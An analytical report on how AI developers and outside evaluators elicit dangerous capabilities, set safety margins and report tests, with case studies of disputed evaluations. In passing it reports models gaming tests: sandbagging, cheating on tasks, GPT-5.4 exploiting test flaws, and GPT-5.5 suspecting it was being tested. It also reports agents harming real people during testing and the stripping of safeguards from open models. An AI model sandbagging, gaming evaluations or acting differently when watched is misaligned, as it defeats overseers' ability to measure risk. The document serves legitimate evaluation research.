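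No team can try every known technique, so in its example protocol METR asks only whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. METR considers a month of unsuccessful work by a developer's own team moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort, though it acknowledges that the team may have missed an easy trick.

Searching for better elicitation techniques can also do harm. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that evaluators either miss capabilities and create false confidence, or publicly help everyone get more out of the models. Evaluators can reduce the second problem by publishing scores and budgets while keeping the most useful methods confidential, though this makes their work harder to check. In permissive testing, agents may also act against real people, as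 they did in the tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*.

### The best anyone will find before the next assessment

A decision to release a model has consequences for months. Scaffolds improve and tokens become cheaper in that time, so an attack that costs too much today may be affordable before the developer tests again. If the developer considers only today's techniques, its assessment could be out of date soon after release.

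But nobody can test with a technique that does not exist yet, and forecasts are unreliable. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an early attempt from 2024, warns that it contains a lot of guesswork. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and it later revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

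These trends compare successive models, so they do not show how much one model gains from better elicitation. They are more relevant if the developer keeps training a model after its release. Developers can best handle the uncertainty by testing with existing techniques and allowing for later ones in the safety margin.

### How the answer changes with the threat

The right yardstick depends on what the user can do to the model and whether the developer can still withdraw it.

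| Threat | Effort to match | What the margin must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Novice using a chat service | The customer's product, with the best prompts in circulation | Better prompts and new features before the next test |
| Funded group that can fine-tune | The group's budget, spent on the best known methods | New methods and cheaper computation before the next test |
| Thief or downloader who holds the weights | The best known technique, with unrestricted fine-tuning | Improvements for as long as the model is useful to an attacker |
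| Model acting on its own | The developer's best internal set-up | Sandbagging, and any new tools or permissions |

A novice does not need to invent a clever prompt, because a skilled user may post one online. METR warns that even when nobody can fine-tune a model, it is hard to bound what many users could achieve with prompts and tools. Novices mainly struggle to judge the answers, so repeated attempts should help them less than they help experts.

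The problem changes most when outsiders hold the weights, because the developer cannot take them back after a worrying result. Safeguards may not last either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tested two families of open models and found that removing their safeguards increased the estimated danger more in larger models. It used harmless questions to estimate dangerous knowledge, so the exact figures are uncertain. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

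For risks from a model acting on its own, the developer needs to test the model with the tools, computation and permissions it has inside the company, because there is no outside attacker to match. These may exceed anything that customers get. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify this.

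### The safety margin

A safety margin lets a developer act on a test that may understate what the model can do. METR's example protocol separates three judgements: how much risk is acceptable, how dangerous a model with a given score would be, and how much to add to the score to allow for later training or elicitation. The developer tests the model, adds the margin to its score and compares the total with the threshold. A critic can then accept the measured score but dispute the margin.

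The protocol measures ability on a scale designed to make such additions meaningful. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one below. Adding up the model's success rates across the levels gives a total, L, which converts to a time horizon in hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60.

For example, a model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none at higher levels, has an L of about 3.3 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Raising L by half a level doubles the horizon.

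METR wanted the whole protocol to cost less than $2 million. It tentatively suggested that a time horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer then scaled up the model fourfold. The one-hour threshold is of little use now, because a year ago METR, using a later method, estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

To estimate how large a margin should be, METR (2024) measured how much GPT-4 had gained from work done after its initial training. It used 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions, with a budget of 500,000 tokens each. In the same basic scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but this gain was not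 statistically significant.

METR concluded that a developer should fine-tune a model competently before testing it, and that large gains after that might be hard to find. It had chosen some tasks because similar agents could solve them and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, both of which may have exaggerated the gains it measured. It may also have underestimated them, because it had limited access for fine-tuning and left out several obvious techniques.

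More recent measurements show that the gain can be much larger than eight points. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is 60 times METR's budget in 2024. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which extra computation stopped helping. Yet METR found no clear gain from switching to Claude Code or Codex. A developer therefore needs to estimate the gain for its own model and type of task.

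METR has also calculated a margin for future models. It started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, combined the uncertainty in that measurement with a range of past growth rates, and took a figure near the top of the results. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a particularly large increase in computation could break the trend.

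### An invented case: 30% against a threshold of 50%

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the capability threshold is 50%. The developer expects a funded attacker to gain 10 percentage points through better elicitation, and another 15 points to come from improvements before the next test.

| What the developer counts | Score | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score only | 30% | Yes |
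| With the attacker's gain | 40% | Yes |
| With later improvements | 45% | Yes |
| With both gains | 55% | No |

The model passes with either gain alone but fails with both. The measured score is also imprecise, since with 100 tasks its 95% confidence interval is roughly 21% to 39%.

The attacker's 10 points are a guess unless someone has tried to obtain them. The increase Wei and colleagues found would add about 12 points here, but it came from a weaker model on easier tasks. The best scaffold in Starace's study would add far more, while METR's comparison with commercial products suggests that a new scaffold might add nothing.

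The 15 points are even less certain. If the developer based them on AISI's eight-month doubling time, and the score rises by the same amount with each doubling, the revised figure of 4.7 months would raise them to about 26. The two gains could overlap, because the attacker may already be using a method that the developer expects to spread later. If the gains overlap by five points, the total falls to 50%.

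If the attacker's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, the later gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 25, and the two are independent, the model has about a 72% chance of reaching the threshold. To reduce that chance to 10%, the developer would need a margin of about 36 points and could pass only models that scored 14% or less.

Such a wide margin gives the developer a good reason to find out more. It could pay a team to play the attacker for a few weeks and replace the guess of 10 points with a measurement. It could also halve the time until its next test. If that halved the later gain to 7.5 points, the expected total would be 47.5%, which still leaves a very thin margin of 2.5 points.

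The developer should publish how it arrived at both figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asked for more detail on the enhancements and forecasts behind one company's "safety buffer". Barnett and Thiergart would have regulation require a company to halt development if it could not adequately justify such assumptions.

### Does strict elicitation overstate the risk?

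Critics of strict elicitation can reasonably object that a high test score may not translate into real harm. A test usually gives the model a clear goal and working tools, while a real attacker must deal with defenders, missing information and the police. METR found that agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. If a developer adds a wide margin to a score that already overstates the danger, it may restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

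The objection is sound, but a weaker test is the wrong remedy. Suppose a fully elicited model scores 60%, and the developer estimates that real defences would halve its success rate to 30%. A poor scaffold might also produce a score of 30%, but only by accident, and nobody could tell how much allowance for defences that score included. If the developer then halved the score to account for defences, it would get 15% and badly underestimate the risk.

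The correction should be made in the risk model, where others can see it and change it. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it treated the projected horizon as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, then judged that even 20 hours fell short of what its threat scenarios required. The Code also makes risk modelling and risk estimation separate steps from testing.

Such corrections can go out of date. In its assessment, METR cited its early-2025 study, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. METR (2026) has since tried to update that result but considers the new data unreliable, partly because more programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Their refusal probably made the tools look less helpful than they were. A developer that still relied on the old slowdown might discount its test scores too heavily.

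Some overstatement comes from the test itself, particularly when a model cheats. AISI manually reviews transcripts so that cheating does not inflate its published estimates. This removes false successes without making real ones harder to achieve.

False alarms are also less of a burden if the developer does not have to respond with its most expensive safeguards straight away. METR's protocol suggests setting cautious thresholds and, when a model crosses one, pausing to develop better tests. But a company under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants, so METR wants independent experts to scrutinise them.

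## How do developers compare when outsiders score their elicitation?

Outsiders who scored companies' written promises on elicitation ranked OpenAI first and Google DeepMind well behind, but experts who graded how the same companies assess risk in general gave both a C+. The results differ partly because the graders looked at different things. A company can be scored on what it promises in its safety framework, what it reports in its system cards, or what its testers actually did.

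A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the developer in the invented hacking test copied OpenAI's elicitation clause into its own framework and accurately reported in its system card that it capped each attempt at 2 million tokens. It would score well on its promise and probably on its report, but 37 of its 100 results would still be refusals or unfinished attempts.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Conversely, a company may test carefully but publish very little about it.

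### What companies promise

In the December 2025 framework study, the rating group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. For full marks, the company must explain in its framework why those methods would reveal everything such attackers could get out of the model, and give details such as how much computation it uses for fine-tuning.

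The table shows each company's score on this criterion and on two related ones, which cover how often the company repeats its tests and how it accounts for later improvements such as new scaffolds.

| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Frequency of tests | Later improvements | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% | 18% |
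| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 24% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

SaferAI gave OpenAI the top score for setting out several elicitation strategies with "nuance and expertise". Anthropic and Microsoft scored lower because they gave no figures. Naver scored 90% for its testing schedule, which commits it to frequent tests, but zero for elicitation. OpenAI's zero for test frequency seems harsh because its framework lists events that require a new test, but the criterion is based on fixed intervals of time and computation.

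Elicitation has very little effect on the overall ranking. After SaferAI's weights for the criterion and the three levels of categories above it, the criterion's share of the total is

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.015,

or 1.5%. A perfect elicitation clause would raise xAI's overall score only from 16% to 17.5%. OpenAI's 15-point lead over Anthropic on elicitation is worth about 0.2 points overall, and Anthropic still finishes ahead.

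Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because SaferAI graded version 2.2 of the company's policy. The current promise of "significant effort" would probably score 10% or less on elicitation.

### What companies report

A system card describes tests that have already taken place, so it should give a better idea of a company's elicitation than a promise does. In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Three of its items concern elicitation. The developer should report:

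- the exact version of the model it tested;
- which safeguards were active during the test, and any changes it made to its elicitation;
- the elicitation techniques it used, in sufficient detail.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, but none even partially met the item on elicitation techniques. The same was true of six of the other 22 items scored. Many system cards give some basic information about elicitation, but readers may need more to judge whether a set-up better suited to the model would have raised its score.

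The cards differed more on the checklist as a whole. For each card's best-documented test, the o3 card at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable items, the Claude 4 card 11 of 23 and the Gemini card 5 of 19. These totals cover everything from grading to comparisons with human experts, so they don't rank the companies on elicitation. They also vary within a single card, as the o3 card met only 8 of 22 items for another test.

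One of Reed and colleagues' examples shows how much the answer format can affect a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The o3 card named the format OpenAI used, and SecureBio published its recommended version only after the card came out. But someone who read only the card could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

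Developers may have good reasons to leave out details of their elicitation, because those details could help attackers or be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show the full details to an independent third party, who could then publicly confirm that the elicitation followed best practice.

Outside evaluators leave out important details too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers on nine kinds of information, from 0 for none to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86 overall and 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, including computation and time. Only seven reports gave any information about access and resources, and none gave enough for full marks. Only some reports described the testers' scaffolds in detail.

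Outside evaluators did not always report more fully than developers. METR's report on o1 averaged 0.78, slightly below the 0.89 for OpenAI's own system card, while a report on o1 by government institutes scored 1.25. Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company's average would be a poor predictor of its next report's score. Staufer and colleagues assessed only how thoroughly the reports described the work, so a team could get full marks for the item on review by stating that nobody had reviewed its evaluation and explaining why.

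Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents, and found that only two required or recommended reporting the missing information about testers' access and resources. One was the EU's framework, which at the time included the third draft of the Code of Practice.

More recent government advice partly fills this gap. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post in a series by members of the international evaluation network, asks evaluators to explain whether a test represents a typical, expert or malicious user, and whether it measures success in a single trial or after hundreds of differently worded requests. It also recommends reporting the model's version and settings, the statistical uncertainty of the results, and any relationship with the developer.

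The Canadian post's request for any settings that could affect the results would cover token budgets and scaffolds, although the post does not name either. It also suggests different levels of disclosure for different readers. For example, the public might get a general description of an attack method, while a government institute gets the method itself. This would make it harder for a developer to cite security as a reason for telling nobody how it elicited a capability.

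### What testers did

No public scorecard measures elicitation directly, since that would require someone to watch or repeat the tests. The closest is an unscored indicator from the Future of Life Institute, which in November 2025 listed the techniques that eight companies had reported and set them beside the Code of Practice's requirements.

Anthropic's entry, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the most specific about which techniques the company used in which tests. In biological and chemical tests, testers used a helpful-only model, tools, and prompts they had revised after studying failures. They also reported results for five attempts at long virology questions and allowed flexible token limits in hacking tests.

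OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges. OpenAI also used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and customised prompts "where relevant", but did not specify in the system card which tests used them, so readers cannot tell whether a low score on a particular biological test came from a model that was still refusing questions.

Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts at hacking tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its tests of AI research skills, it mentioned 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set of runs totals about 32 hours, so the choice was between more attempts and longer ones. The entry lists no helpful-only model or fine-tuning.

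The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". This means the Institute found no account of elicitation by these companies, though they may have done some.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) keeps elicitation as one of six indicators in its risk assessment section. That section is meant to judge the assessments companies carry out, not the ones they promise. However, seven experts grade the section only as a whole, and it also covers things like outside testing and rewards for finding vulnerabilities. A company's grade could therefore rise because it hired more outside testers, even if its elicitation had not improved.

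The table compares the framework scores with the Institute's findings.

| Company | Score for elicitation promise | Reported techniques (November 2025) | Risk assessment grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | Several, often without naming the test | C+ |
| Anthropic | 75%, for a clause since removed | Several, mostly tied to kinds of test | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | Several, with numbers of attempts | C+ |
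| Meta | 50% | None found | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | None found | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai | No framework | None found | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not covered | F |

The three leading companies score highest on most of these measures, and companies that publish nothing score poorly on all of them. Results are similar across the measures partly because they share much of the same evidence. Meta has the clearest gap between promise and report. Its framework gets the same score as Google DeepMind's, but no elicitation techniques are listed for Llama 4.

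Anthropic's case shows that a company's promises and its apparent practice can move in opposite directions. The 2026 index praises the company for "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. The Institute collected evidence for the index until 3 June, more than three months after Anthropic removed elicitation from its policy. Someone reading only the policy would probably have concluded that Anthropic's tests had become weaker.

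### Academic researchers' tests

Academic papers often leave out the same information, though academics have no product to protect. In an audit that first appeared in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 papers and included 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They obtained the full text of 4,766.

Only 5.6% of full-text papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had any. Gringras and Salahshoor could check every relevant setting for 3,052 papers, and 36 of those (1.2%) disclosed them all. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for early 2026.

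Academics also tend to test older or weaker models. The audit measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the strongest model available at the estimated time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The estimate depends on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers do not report. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The typical delay may therefore be much shorter than the main figure suggests, although researchers who record their dates may also choose their models more carefully.

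Using an old model is a different fault from under-eliciting a current one, but their effects can combine. Gringras and Salahshoor applied their calculation, which multiplies nine losses together, to a score of 80.8% on a real programming benchmark, and the result was about 10%. The size of the drop is very uncertain because they had direct comparisons for only three of the losses, and each comparison also involved an older model.

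The audit provides strong evidence of under-reporting but weaker evidence of under-elicitation, because researchers may have chosen good settings without reporting them. It also covers applied research in general, and specialists who test for dangerous capabilities may well do better. Still, academic authorship alone is no reason to assume that a model's low score reflects good elicitation.

### How reliable are the scores?

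Different graders might have given the same companies different marks. In the SaferAI study, one researcher scored the elicitation criterion for every company, and two others reviewed the scores. The team revised them until few disagreements remained, so readers cannot tell from the final scores how far apart the researchers were at first. A score of 50% means that a framework addresses a subject "moderately", while 75% means that it addresses the subject "well", and reasonable people could disagree about which score a framework deserves. SaferAI does publish its reasoning for every score, so readers can challenge it.

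Reed and colleagues used a stricter procedure for most tests. Two of them scored each test independently, then all three discussed the results and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one person initially scored the Gemini card, because time was short. The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades but keeps the individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator. Readers of the final C+ therefore can't tell how much weight each expert gave elicitation, which could vary widely.

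Gringras and Salahshoor mainly used an AI model to classify papers, but they published figures on its reliability. On the most important subjective questions, its agreement with a second AI model was at least 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is reasonable but still allows many individual errors. Such errors matter less in an audit of thousands of papers than in a comparison of three system cards.

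Some graders also had a stake in what they were grading. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, and disclosed this. Reed and his co-authors all helped to write STREAM, so they know the checklist well but are less likely than an outsider to question whether its criteria are the right ones.

All these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute tries to fill the gaps with a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered for the 2026 edition. The other four companies did not, so they may have missed credit for work they keep private. But companies that answer are describing their own tests, and can describe them favourably.

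For the comparison of system cards, Reed and colleagues also sent each company's safety team a summary of its marks, invited objections and considered them before settling the final marks. This would catch a grader who had overlooked a paragraph, but it would not reveal a weak test that the company had described well.

SaferAI's method in particular rewards firm wording. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may", even if both run identical tests, so a company could raise its score just by rewording its policy. Rewarding firm wording is reasonable, because outsiders can hold a company only to a clear promise. But laws such as California's discourage the precise commitments that score highest, so a falling score could mean that a company is testing less thoroughly, or only that it has become more careful about what it puts in writing.

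## Which reported tests have outside researchers found wanting, and what did developers reply?

Outside researchers have criticised tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In some cases they thought the testers had elicited too little of the model's ability, and in others they accepted the score but disputed what the developer concluded from it. A better scaffold can correct a score that is too low, but the second complaint requires the developer to explain why a score of, say, 80% should count as safe.

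### A few days with o1-preview

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and outside testers had little time to learn how to use it. According to the system card, OpenAI gave METR an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September.

METR ran o1-preview as an agent on tasks that take many steps. In a basic scaffold, it did worse than models already on sale and seemed to struggle with tools and feedback. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having o1-preview advise another model and by choosing among several options at each step. The resulting agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in METR's tests at the time.

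METR still could not determine the upper limit of the model's ability, and it expected that more computation or a little fine-tuning would raise the score again. OpenAI included this warning in its system card, but its Safety Advisory Group rated the model low risk for autonomy after reviewing the company's own tests.

Those tests had a different weakness. OpenAI ran many of them on a near-final version of the model. With 12 attempts per task, that version solved 26.7% of high-school hacking challenges and 2.5% of professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI disclosed both sets of figures and judged that the model fell short of medium risk either way. The difference probably did not matter at such low scores, but a similar difference could change the decision on a model close to a threshold.

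When the full o1 model followed in December 2024, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* objected that OpenAI had again tested a different version from the one it released. But *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research group FAR.AI, rated OpenAI's reporting on o1 the most transparent among the companies it compared, because OpenAI gave results from before and after it added safeguards.

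### Meta's hacking tests

Meta's case is simpler because other researchers repeated the tests. In 2024 Meta published a set of hacking tasks called CyberSecEval 2, on which language models scored poorly. Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. But it had not let the models reason step by step or use tools.

A Google security team later gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. He objects that Meta could not have known from its own test that the model was safe, though he does not think the higher score means the model was dangerous.

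Stein-Perlman reports that Meta listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation in the next version of the tests but kept the same method. The repeat settled the question of elicitation because it used the same tasks and changed only the set-up.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the gap with METR

Stein-Perlman's June 2025 review also covers an unresolved dispute over RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster.

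Anthropic ran modified versions of four of these tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model averaged 0.2386 on Anthropic's scale, where 0 is the score of the starting solution given to the model and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution. Anthropic used this result, along with three other kinds of test, to argue that the model could not do the work of a junior researcher.

According to Stein-Perlman, the previous Sonnet model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. The score was therefore 0.30 higher with METR's set-up than with Anthropic's, about ten times the gain from moving to the newer model.

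Anthropic had partly anticipated the objection. Its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", it wrote in the system card, and it aimed to reduce these in future. It also reported that, for this group of tests, the model had tools and an external memory, and the testers revised their prompts after studying failures. These are sensible methods, so some of the gap may come from the modified tasks or the scoring. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he accepted that there might be a good reason for the difference and wanted Anthropic to explain it.

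He also objected that Anthropic had run one of the tasks only four times, although the results varied widely between trials. If single trials had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval around an average of four would be roughly ±0.48, which would make the result for that task almost useless. But the task contributes only a quarter of the overall average, so it would add about ±0.12 of uncertainty to that average. The criticism is fair, but one small sample would not explain a gap of 0.30.

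Later results do not settle the dispute either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published records, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 97% across all seven tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 45%. These models are newer, and the page scores each attempt as a pass or a fail instead of comparing it with an expert's. The figures do show that no one can still rely on low RE-Bench scores for reassurance about the strongest models.

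### One attempt or ten?

Anthropic also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 software problems that would each take a person more than an hour. The model solved an average of 9.65 problems (23%) over 20 attempts, below the threshold of 50%.

Stein-Perlman argues that testing a model with a single attempt at each task understates how useful it is, because people can often try several times or pick the best of several outputs. He points out that Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. Anthropic reasoned that a developer could probably improve a model that passes 10% of the time until it passes far more often.

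For these 42 problems, pass@10 could have been from 23%, if the model always solved the same ones, to about 93%, if all the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent. Anthropic had already made 20 attempts, so it could have calculated pass@10 without running the test again.

The model came closer to the threshold in another of Anthropic's tests, in which it had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. The threshold was a 20% success rate. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 30%, so the test could not establish whether the model's true success rate was above or below the threshold.

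Using pass@1 is arguably reasonable here. Anthropic was asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and an employee who gets a task right once in ten tries is not much use unless somebody can quickly pick out the right answer. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him. A company can defend either measure if it sets a suitable threshold for the measure it uses.

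According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later changed its scoring method to allow for multiple attempts, which raised the same model's score to about 0.72.

### When the outside test is the weaker one

OpenAI makes the same complaint about outside evaluators in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), arguing that a poor scaffold can hide what its models can do. In its example, GPT-5.5 does better at simulated attacks on computer networks when the scaffold uses compaction, which keeps the relevant information from earlier in a long task. An evaluator whose scaffold lacks this feature would therefore under-elicit the model.

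OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when they stop testing. It cites AISI's network tests, in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI now advises evaluators on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding product.

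METR found no significant gain from Codex when it compared scaffolds, but it tested the older GPT-5 on different tasks, so its result may not contradict OpenAI's argument. That argument is strongest for long attacks, where a model can easily lose track of what it has already learned. OpenAI benefits if evaluators use its product, but stronger elicitation also makes a high danger score more likely, which is not in its interest.

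AISI has been open about the limits of its own tests. When it first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial network. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A newer version later completed the attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks. That supports AISI's caution, but because the model had changed, it does not show how much more the first version could have achieved with better elicitation.

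Outside tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. OpenAI reports that METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. METR's reviewers cut the estimate to about 6 hours after finding that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

Some checks on elicitation have favoured the developer. METR asked OpenAI a list of questions about GPT-5 to check whether anything might make the test results misleading. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence in the results. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging.

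Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to provoke sandbagging in GPT-5.5. It gave the model reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. However, its reasoning in 52% of these cases showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control cases. This makes the result less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

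### Fine-tuning gpt-oss as an attacker would

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler praised OpenAI for being the only company to promise to test models fine-tuned for specific dangerous tasks. But he found limited evidence that it had done so. OpenAI then dropped the general requirement from its safety framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

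Four months later, OpenAI did run such tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tried to make two versions of the model as dangerous as it could. It trained one on biological tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and the other on hacking challenges. Both did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields.

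OpenAI had asked METR and other outsiders to review the method before it ran the final experiments. It showed them a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, including seven on elicitation. OpenAI adopted five of those seven, among them all four that METR considered urgent:

- It added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions.
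- It showed how the results of one test changed with more computation.
- It set out what it assumed about an attacker's skill, data and computing power.
- It reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers to separate refusals from a lack of ability.

OpenAI was less willing to run additional tests, adopting only two of the six that METR suggested. It counted nine adopted recommendations in all, while METR lists eight in its table and classes one more as partly addressed.

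This is good evidence that an outside review can improve elicitation before a release, although OpenAI limited the review. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

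OpenAI told METR much less about what results would put a model in the High category. It first answered that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not reveal them. Readers can therefore judge much of the elicitation behind gpt-oss but cannot tell which score would have changed the decision.

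### What would a dangerous biology score look like?

Luca Righetti, who later joined Reed and McCaslin in comparing system cards, raised a similar question about o1-preview in 2024. OpenAI rated that model medium risk for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which meant it could help experts but not novices. A high rating would have obliged the company to add safeguards before release.

OpenAI released the model before finishing a laboratory study that would test practical help more directly, and relied instead on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that these tests could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed them.

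| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory instructions) | 81% | About 79%, with internet search |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 69%, near-final version | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning work with DNA) | 39%, near-final version | 60%, with specialist software |

The model clearly trailed the experts only on Cloning Scenarios. Righetti noted that it had to answer those questions in one go, without the software that the experts used. The evidence for this complaint about elicitation is mixed. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models tools, including DNA software, and found no clear effect on this test.

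Righetti's main objection was to how OpenAI interpreted its results. On ProtocolQA the model already matched the experts, so better elicitation could only have strengthened the case against OpenAI's conclusion. He argued that the published tests could not show that o1-preview was safe, but he did not claim that it was dangerous. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to make the argument, which other companies had not done.

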